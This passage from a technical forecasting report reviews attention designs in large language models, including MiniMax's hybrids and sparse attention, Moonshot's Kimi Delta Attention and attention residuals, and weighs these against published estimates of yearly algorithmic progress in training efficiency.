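MiniMax has used three attention designs in about a year and a half and has explained its reasons more fully than most laboratories. *MiniMax-01*, from January 2025, describes a model with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token. The model combined "lightning attention", a fast implementation of linear attention, with occasional full-attention layers, and MiniMax trained it on texts of up to a million tokens.

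According to Sun, MiniMax's small hybrids did as well as full attention on the usual benchmarks of the time for general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts or steps. The team then built a test for this weakness that needed less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not trust the new test to predict results at a still larger scale or to reveal other weaknesses. MiniMax gives no figures for the deficit, so forecasters cannot convert it into an equivalent amount of compute.

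Linear attention is more sensitive than full attention to low-precision numbers, which developers use to save memory and time. MiniMax had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on M1, the model between MiniMax-01 and M2. The speed of many linear designs is also limited by memory access, even in training.

Existing tools for serving models did not fit linear layers either. With prefix caching, a server saves its work on a text and reuses it when a later request begins with the same text. Full attention stores separate keys and values for every token, so the server can reuse them up to any point. A linear layer has only a fixed-size running state, which the server can't rewind to an earlier token unless it saved a copy there. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. When the model rejects a token, the server also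 has to rewind the linear layer's state.

Moonshot's prices show how much caching matters. Kimi K3 costs $0.30 per million input tokens when the server has already processed the text and $3.00 when it has not. Kimi reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is cached, and at 90% the average price is $0.57. Without caching, customers would pay over five times as much for input, while replacing three-quarters of the attention layers can save at most a factor of four. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but a hybrid that broke caching could easily lose money on coding agents.

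MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers of M2, released in October 2025. It had first tried to convert the model to a hybrid of full and sliding-window attention, continuing pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in several configurations. It varied the proportion of windowed attention, mixed the two kinds both within and between layers, and changed how the model encodes position. The next table gives some results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

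| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from a text in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
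| τ²-bench, retail customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench, telecoms customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who had run only the first three tests would have reported a saving with no loss of quality. The hybrid was weaker at 128,000 tokens and in translation, and fine-tuning did not fix this.

The results after fine-tuning are more mixed than MiniMax's public account suggests. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* repeats that account, stating that every variant did extremely poorly on agent tasks. In the published comparison, the hybrid beat full attention on two of seven agent benchmarks and trailed on a third, GAIA, by 51.5 to 53.4, or two questions out of 103. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the designs of new models, makes a similar point in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* and finds the larger gaps in the long-text tests run before fine-tuning.

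The experiment was also narrower than the question people usually cite it for. It tested sliding windows rather than the linear attention in MiniMax-01, and it converted a model that had already begun training with full attention. Sun believes the attention patterns that find and copy distant information form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. A hybrid trained from the start might have done better.

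Other laboratories' results make that plausible. After MiniMax had run its early experiments, OpenAI released gpt-oss, which uses sliding windows in half of its layers, and Sun admits the design was a surprise. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that a sliding-window hybrid matched or beat models with full attention in every layer. Xiaomi credits a learnable bias that lets a token attend to little or nothing when nothing is relevant. MiniMax had tried a related trick, and Sun denies that it was the issue. The two teams may have trained their hybrids differently.

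M3, released in 2026, replaced full attention with MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), whose speed on Nvidia chips is discussed in an earlier section. Sun is one of its developers. Unlike a sliding window, MSA can pick blocks from anywhere in the text, so its design doesn't force it to lose distant information.

This time Lai and colleagues at MiniMax trained one 109-billion-parameter model with MSA almost from the start and converted another to MSA after 2.6 trillion of its 3 trillion training tokens. On 8,000-token texts, the first model scored 84.2 on RULER, the converted model 77.2 and a model with full attention 79.8. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It lost 1.4 points on finding common and frequent words, a task similar to the one on which the sliding-window hybrid had lost 18.

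These tests still don't cover everything that went wrong before. For agent tasks, Lai and colleagues compared only how well the models predicted the text of the tasks, not how often they completed the tasks. They give no 128,000-token results for the model trained with MSA from the start. The comparison used about a sixteenth of M2's pretraining compute, and MiniMax-01's deficits had appeared only at a larger scale. MiniMax has nevertheless released M3, which suggests it was satisfied with checks it has not published.

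### The move to hybrids elsewhere

While MiniMax was going back to full attention, Moonshot was moving the other way. In 2025 it released Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter hybrid built on a new kind of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). In ordinary linear attention, the running total is a matrix S:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t · v_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, so the second term is a matrix that stores the value under the key. Nothing ever leaves the total, and old entries interfere with new ones. KDA first removes what is out of date:

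S_t = (I − β_t · k_t · k_tᵀ) · Diag(α_t) · S_(t−1) + β_t · k_t · v_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything multiplied by it unchanged, and the key has length 1. If β is 1, the first bracket erases what the state held under this key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. If β is 0, the token writes nothing to the state. The numbers in α, between 0 and 1, make old information fade at a separate rate for each row of the state. An earlier version, Gated DeltaNet, uses the same formula with only one rate for each attention head. Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models.

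In July 2026 Moonshot used KDA in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many as Kimi Linear. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters, about 35 times as many as in Kimi Linear. The share of full-attention layers stayed at about 26%. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 7 of 27 layers in Kimi Linear and 24 of 93 in Kimi K3, and finds a median share of one quarter in seven hybrid models from 2026.

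| Model | Released | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 18 of 36 | sliding window |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 62 of 62 | none |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | 2025 | 7 of 27 | KDA |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 2026 | 16 of 64 | Gated DeltaNet |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (Yandex) | 2026 | 12 of 48 | KDA |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 24 of 93 | KDA |
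| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 0 of 93 | 69 KDA, 24 sparse |

*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) gives the counts for gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. It also describes Google's Gemma 4 as a hybrid with sliding windows and a minority of full-attention layers.

The laboratories probably agree on a quarter partly because they influenced one another. Of the four models in the table with about a quarter, two come from Moonshot, and Yandex started from the Qwen3-Next design and then adopted Moonshot's attention. Teams read one another's reports, and a ratio that works is a natural default for the next team. Nobody has published a search at frontier scale showing that a quarter is better than, say, a sixth.

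Adoption by a laboratory that did not invent the method is stronger evidence, since re-tests found that methods often do best in their inventors' own codebase. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, list models from the Korean company Upstage and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Ant Group among those that use KDA. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the benefit to Upstage, whose 250-billion-parameter model can handle a million tokens, compared with 128,000 for its predecessor. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, where it replaced the full attention that remained in 24 of K3's layers.

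Moonshot also dealt with one of Sun's objections. It acknowledges that KDA makes ordinary prefix caching difficult, but it wrote a version of prefix caching that supports KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Sun had said in 2025 that the engineering problems looked solvable.

How much compute the hybrids saved is much less clear. Moonshot reports about 2.5× better "scaling efficiency" for K3 than for K2, its 2025 model, but this figure combines the effects of KDA, sparser experts, a new residual design, and better data and training recipes. Unless some of the other changes reduced efficiency, KDA contributed at most 2.5×.

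Yandex published the most useful breakdown. It trained four versions of its 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used the Qwen3-Next design, and the next three added Yandex's new data, architecture and hyperparameters one after another. The average score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new data, to 68.6 with the new architecture and to 69.1 with the new hyperparameters. The architecture contributed less than half as much as the data.

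That gain is also smaller than Yandex's earlier tests suggested. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA added 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge and reasoning test, and 2 to 6 points on mathematics tests. The new residual design added about 3 more points on MMLU-Pro and nearly 5 on school mathematics. At 80 billion parameters, the two changes together raised the MMLU-Pro average by 3.3 points, and the mathematics average fell by 0.7.

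Gains measured one at a time may not add up, and the larger comparison kept hyperparameters chosen for the old design. The mathematics average rose by 3.3 points once Yandex updated the hyperparameters, but nobody ran the old architecture with the new settings, so the old architecture might have improved as much. Yandex also compared one hybrid with another, so a forecaster can't use the experiment to estimate what either hybrid gained or lost relative to full attention.

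### Attention residuals and hyper-connections

Two changes to the path between layers did badly in the Tencent test but have since been used in large models. One of them, attention residuals, takes a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs instead of the running sum used by ordinary residual connections. Each layer compares a learned query with those outputs and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, much as full attention does with tokens. The practical version groups layers into blocks to save memory, and Raschka's *attention residuals* reports about eight blocks in the large experiments.

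Chen and colleagues, of Moonshot's Kimi team, presented the method in *Attention Residuals* (March 2026). They trained models of five sizes, and the new design matched the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute. This is one of the few adopted changes with a published compute-equivalent gain. The paper reports that the method adds under 4% to training time, so the net gain is about 1.2×. If effective compute grows 5× a year, this gain brings a threshold forward by about six weeks.

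Chen and colleagues then added the method to the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, where it improved results on every task they tried. Four months after the paper, Moonshot released K3 with attention residuals. Yandex also found that the method lowered the loss of its 5- to 15-billion-parameter models by about 0.017 in its own codebase.

A forecaster who relied on the Tencent test, where attention residuals did worse than the baseline, would have entered a gain of 1×. This error is small, but it is in the direction that critics of shared-recipe tests had warned about. Implementation details may explain the Tencent result. Yandex, for instance, added a learned scale to the step that compares layers and kept it because it improved results.

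Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, keep several running sums side by side and learn how to mix them from one layer to the next. The Tencent team cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that used them, but it probably confused V3 with V4, from 2026. According to Raschka's notes, V4 uses a revised form called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which limits how the sums can mix. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses this form, with four parallel sums. I know of no large model that uses the original, unconstrained version, so a test of the original, like Tencent's, may be weak evidence about the method that laboratories adopted.

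### From first claim to use

The next table sets the early claims beside what happened later.

| Claim | Tested on | Deployed in | Reported at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear-attention hybrid matches full attention (MiniMax, January 2025) | small hybrids | MiniMax-01, 456 billion parameters | weaker multi-hop reasoning; dropped for M2 in October 2025 |
| Sliding windows can replace part of full attention (MiniMax, 2025) | models of M2's size | no MiniMax model | 72 against 90 on common words at 128,000 tokens |
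| A KDA hybrid can replace most full attention (Moonshot, 2025) | 48 billion parameters | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, July 2026 | about 2.5× over K2 from all changes together |
| Attention residuals save compute (Moonshot, March 2026) | five sizes, then 48 billion | Kimi K3, July 2026 | small, consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost |
| MSA matches full attention (MiniMax, June 2026) | 109 billion parameters | MiniMax M3, 2026 | nearly identical loss in the 109-billion test |

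Most of these methods are much older than the claims in the table. Researchers proposed linear attention for Transformers in 2020. DeltaNet added the erasing step in 2021, Gated DeltaNet then added fading, and KDA refined it in 2025. Linear attention took about five years to reach its first very large model, whose maker then abandoned the method, and six years and three redesigns to reach Kimi K3. Sliding windows took about five years to go from a 2020 paper to gpt-oss. Hyper-connections took about two years and one redesign.

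Attention residuals took only four months to reach the flagship model, but the team that invented them was also training that model, and the method adds a small calculation without restricting the model's access to the text. Methods that do restrict that access took far longer. These delays also understate how long the average promising idea takes, because they cover only ideas that large laboratories eventually used.

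A forecaster should expect a new kind of attention that no large developer has used to take several years and at least one redesign before it affects a frontier run. The forecast should use the gain measured for the redesigned version, since the original may never be used. A method close to one already in use, such as a less compute-intensive indexer for DeepSeek's or MiniMax's sparse attention, could arrive within a year.

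The typical hybrid of 2026 still has full attention in a quarter of its layers, and on long texts those layers take up most of the attention compute. Some of that compute appears unnecessary. Batista and colleagues restricted the full-attention layers of six already trained hybrids to the first 256 tokens, recent tokens and a limited number of relevant ones, without retraining. Average accuracy on 21 long-text datasets stayed within half a point of the original. The models wrote each token 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast at 64,000 tokens in the best cases, and about 2.2 times as fast at 256,000. But the accuracy tests went up to only 64,000 tokens, and every modified version was slower on short texts.

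Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 have gone further and replaced the last full-attention layers with sparse ones. Both still rely on an indexer whose compute grows with the square of the text's length, though with a much smaller constant than full attention's.

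## Comparing single gains with estimates of total algorithmic progress

Laboratories rarely publish a compute-equivalent gain for the methods they adopt, but each adopted method adds to the total improvement in training efficiency, which several groups have estimated. A forecaster can judge the size of a claimed gain by comparing it with that total. If efficiency improves about 3× a year from all causes, an architecture that really cut training compute by 10× would match about two years of progress by the whole field.

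### Estimating the total from released models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses the sizes, training data, dates and log-perplexities of 231 models. It starts from the Chinchilla study's scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. The law describes a single recipe. To let recipes improve, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replace N and D with effective amounts that grow with the model's date:

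N_eff = N · e^(g·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(h·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are fitted growth rates. Compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. This factor is estimated at about 2.8, which means the compute needed halves every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues quote a total reduction of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so it contributed more than better methods did.

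This approach measures how much training recipes improved over time, but it doesn't separate the contributions of a new architecture, a better optimiser and a cleaner dataset.

The harder problem is that later models usually had more compute as well as better methods. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the raw data don't separate the two causes. The fit separates them by assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who led the time-horizon forecast described earlier, objected in 2025 that this assumption can bias the result.

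A fit of capability scores to compute and release year can misestimate algorithmic progress when the quality of laboratories' methods is correlated with their compute. Suppose that ten times the compute raises a score by 10 points, and that laboratories use ten times as much compute every year. If scores rise by 15 points a year, better methods contribute 5 points, equivalent to 3.2× the compute. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, ten times the compute might go with 12 more points among models released in the same year. The fit would then credit compute with 12 of the 15 points, and the remaining 3 would look like a gain of only 1.8×. If the laboratories with the best methods used less compute than their rivals, the same comparison might show 8 points, and the estimate would be 7.5×.

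Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, writes in a review of the evidence for Epoch AI that Whitfill's correction could make the growth rate up to 9× slower, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the 9× applies to the exponential rate, growth of 2.8× a year becomes 1.1×. With updated data, the 2024 paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year, or a halving time of 20 months to 2 months.

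Ho still thinks algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold each year, partly because different methods agree and partly because of comparisons between individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

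### Adding up the known improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct total algorithmic progress from individual gains. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling vectors before each operation instead of after gave the largest gain, 1.87×. The optimiser AdamW gave 1.67× over SGD, rotary position encoding gave 1.44× over the original method, and a gated feed-forward network gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

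If the separate gains multiplied, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the modern Transformer would be 21.7× as efficient as the LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9×, a surviving share of 67% on a log scale. The separate gains from changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55×, but together those changes gave only 1.33×, a share of 23%.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing tests of one component at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't fit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

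The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while single training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. Using the single-run figures would raise the surviving share for the post-2017 changes from 23% to 78% and lower the other share to 58%. Either way, a forecaster who multiplies several published gains will overestimate the total, even if each gain is accurate.

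At this small scale, the individual gains combine to far less than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues also use estimates from other papers of 2× for MoE, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers (which split text into tokens). Multiplied together with the 7.9×, these give about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of that gap closes when they extrapolate to 2023 compute levels, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. The reconstruction now leaves out data and tokenizers, which they consider too uncertain.

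| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the Kaplan recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| MoE and the other changes since 2017 | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. It omits the estimated gains from data and tokenizers, which multiply to about 5× and could explain most of the gap.

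The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The sensitivity test described earlier gave totals as high as 35,860×, so the reconstruction could also have overshot the target. The yearly rates that Gundlach and colleagues compare, 2.83× and 2.1×, also cover different numbers of years. Reaching 22,000× at 2.83× a year takes 9.6 years, while reaching 3,360× at 2.1× a year takes about 11. If both totals are spread over 11 years, the rates are 2.5× and 2.1×.

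If the reconstruction is roughly right, much of the progress came from using more compute on a few methods. Gundlach and colleagues find that at a constant 10^16 FLOPs, a decade of better algorithms may have gained only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives for hardware. Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew along its historical path, but would have risen only 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs. With compute fixed, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to Transformers.

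### Why the rate depends on the reference method

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is measured against an older method, and whether there is any progress can depend on which method is chosen. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of MoE Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Every model has the same 2× gain over dense Transformers, so the rate of progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the gain rises by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm hasn't improved.

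The 63% comes from the difference in scaling exponents. At the 2.4× rise per tenfold increase in compute given earlier, compute growth of 3.5× to 4× a year alone would produce an annual rise of 63% to 71%. The estimate of zero progress against dense Transformers depends on the MoE gain being the same at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, as the Ling team's results suggest, progress would be slow but not zero.

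Both rates lead to the same forecast if the forecaster pairs each with the exponent of the architecture it is measured against. Suppose compute grows 4.1× a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use. Measured against the Transformer, effective compute also grows 4.1× a year, and with the Transformer's exponent of 0.093, the removable loss falls by 12% a year. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute grows 6.7× a year (4.1 × 1.63), but the LSTM's exponent is only 0.067, so the removable loss again falls by 12% a year.

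If a forecaster takes effective compute growth of 6.7× from a history that begins with LSTMs, then applies a scaling law fitted to Transformers, they will predict that the removable loss falls by 16% a year, about a third too much. This mistake is easy to make with the 22,000× total because it counts progress from 2012, five years before the Transformer.

### Better data as a rival explanation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. But their designs are not so different. DeepSeek-V3 uses MoE and newer forms of attention and position encoding, and Ho doubts that these could explain a factor of a million.

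Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho reviews, thinks most of the improvement came from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a great deal for training data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover optimisers, position encodings, rescaling and initialisation. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, to far larger collections filtered by trained classifiers.

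The comparison used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text. Over six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0×, or about 1.5× a year, and better models gave 3.7×, or about 1.24× a year. The two hardly interacted, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The main doubt is whether this holds for large models, because filtering helps less as compute grows. Patel and Han add that frontier models train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla recipe recommends, so a lab that filtered heavily would have to repeat the same text many times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality.

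The experiment may also understate the value of architecture. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of model research was to make very large training runs possible by preventing unstable training or memory shortages. MoE, sparse attention and FlashAttention all help in this way. The problems they solve hardly arise in a run of 10^19 FLOPs, which is a ten-millionth the size of a frontier run of 10^26.

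Estimates of the gain from data also differ widely. The survey by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, although the developers of one newer dataset claim 10×.

Better data is a less convincing explanation for the 22,000× figure, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured perplexity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical use more than perplexity. Ho and colleagues tried to split their 2024 estimate into gains per token and gains per parameter, and attributed most of it to gains per token. But small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result, and a gain per token can come from a better optimiser as well as from better text.

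The LessWrong essay estimates that core changes to the learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a gain of under 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small program that trains a model matching GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. A training run costs $73, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to match the total, so the check shows only that a modest algorithmic gain is compatible with a large fall in cost.

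The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible, gives a similar rate. Entrants document every record, and from these Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress of about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant. Some of that probably comes from using the chips better. In 2024, for example, one update to the underlying software library made training 9% faster.

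### Faster estimates from capability scores

Estimates based on benchmark scores are much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, combined training-compute estimates with scores on a general capability index for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The median slope was 16× a year, and the weighted average was about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

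Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Later developers can use distillation, which does not help whoever builds the best model. The catch-up figure also includes gains from post-training. Ho estimates that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gave a one-time gain of about 10× on some benchmarks.

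Trends fitted to a few models are also unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would make training 5^12, or about 240 million, times more efficient.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a more careful estimate from scores. No benchmark lasts long enough to compare old models with new ones, so they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula predicts a model's score from the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they fitted it to 1,324 scores. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

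capability = k · ln(F) + b

The slope k measures the value of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average over three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at different sizes. Among the best models of each period that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

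The result depends heavily on the slope k. The estimate is 4× a year with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 and 20× with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. When more compute appears to add little, the formula attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low. Their full range is 1× to 50×, and they lacked the data to test whether the rate changes with scale.

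AI capabilities also seem to be improving faster. One analysis found a break in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast, though its method also detects a break in 38% of simulated histories that have none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures and connects it with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute used per answer. None of these is a new architecture, so the faster rate doesn't support claims of architectural gains.

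### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is closer to what an architecture could affect, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and measures one company's models on one set of text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities from this record of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, place the start of the sevenfold speed-up in February 2026.

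A scaling law would predict the opposite. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. Therefore, either the growth rate of effective compute rose or the measurement is wrong.

The effective compute needed to explain the fall in loss depends on how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible. Suppose the loss started at 0.9 and fell by 0.156 in a year. If none of it were irreducible, the fall would need 3.4× the effective compute at a scaling exponent of 0.154, or 7.7× at 0.093. If 0.5 of the loss were irreducible, it would need 25× or 200×, respectively. If OpenAI's training compute grew 5× over that year, better methods and data would have contributed between nothing and about 40×.

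An ordinary explanation is that several years of improvements arrived together. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could apply all that research and use spare computing capacity for larger and larger runs.

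The published values fit this account fairly well. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, or 0.04 a year. That is about twice the rate METR found for 2022 to early 2026, not seven times. A forecaster who extended the faster rate would mistake the release of a backlog for a new trend.

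The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The tokenizer change came in 2024, so it could distort the slow early part of the curve but would not by itself produce a break in 2026.

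Capability and loss do not always move together. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

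Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Kaplan recipe is named after Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

Architecture may explain some of the fall in loss, but the curve can't show how much. A larger training run, a better optimiser or a sparser mixture of experts would lower the loss in the same way. So would a larger share of code in the training text, even with no change to the model, because the test text is OpenAI's own code. OpenAI does not publish its designs, but in the best public breakdown of a comparable change, by Yandex, data accounted for more than twice as much of the improvement as architecture.

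### What is left for one architecture

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, model changes | recipes from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOPs | 1.24× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | core learning algorithm since 2018 | about 1.3× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | time to a fixed loss, same data and model size | 1.6× |
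| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | gain over the LSTM, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | all pretraining progress, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability scores of the best models | 6× |
| Ho, best guess | all training, including post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | matching an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

The first three rows are the right comparison for a new architecture, because they exclude most of the gains from data and post-training. They give a combined gain of 1.24× to 1.6× a year from all changes to models and training methods. At those rates, a realised gain of 3× from one architecture would equal 2.3 to 5 years of progress. Such a gain is possible but rare, so a forecaster who sees one claimed should first look for a weak baseline, a narrow test or a saving that applies only to long texts.

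Some laboratory estimates are higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year, and said that companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Small gains therefore seem to be the most common, and attention residuals, with a net gain of about 1.2× in Moonshot's own tests, are a typical example. If gains multiplied perfectly, six improvements of 1.2× would give a year's progress at the 3× rate. If only 67% of the combined gain survived on a logarithmic scale, as in the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, it would take nine.

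Amodei's figure may also count some compute twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and gets only 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to connect. Its engineers then restore the 60%. A forecast that already counts the extra chips would count the same compute twice if it also counted this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, since the engineers only got the normal output from the chips.

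Even for the Transformer, the estimated gain depends on the method. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the Transformer's gain equalled almost two years of algorithmic progress, or about 8× at 2.8× a year. The reconstruction gives 352×. Scale probably explains part of the difference. A fit that treats the switch as a one-time gain counts any later growth in the Transformer's lead as part of the yearly trend, while the reconstruction counts it as part of the Transformer's gain.

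Adding a newly claimed gain to the trend counts it twice, because the estimate of 2.8× a year already combines the improvements that researchers found and laboratories adopted, including architectures. Suppose a forecast has compute growing 5× a year and methods improving 3× a year, so effective compute grows 15× a year. Adding a separate 2× gain for a new kind of attention would bring every threshold forward by about three months. If that attention method is one of the improvements that will make up next year's 3×, the forecast already includes it and needs no adjustment.

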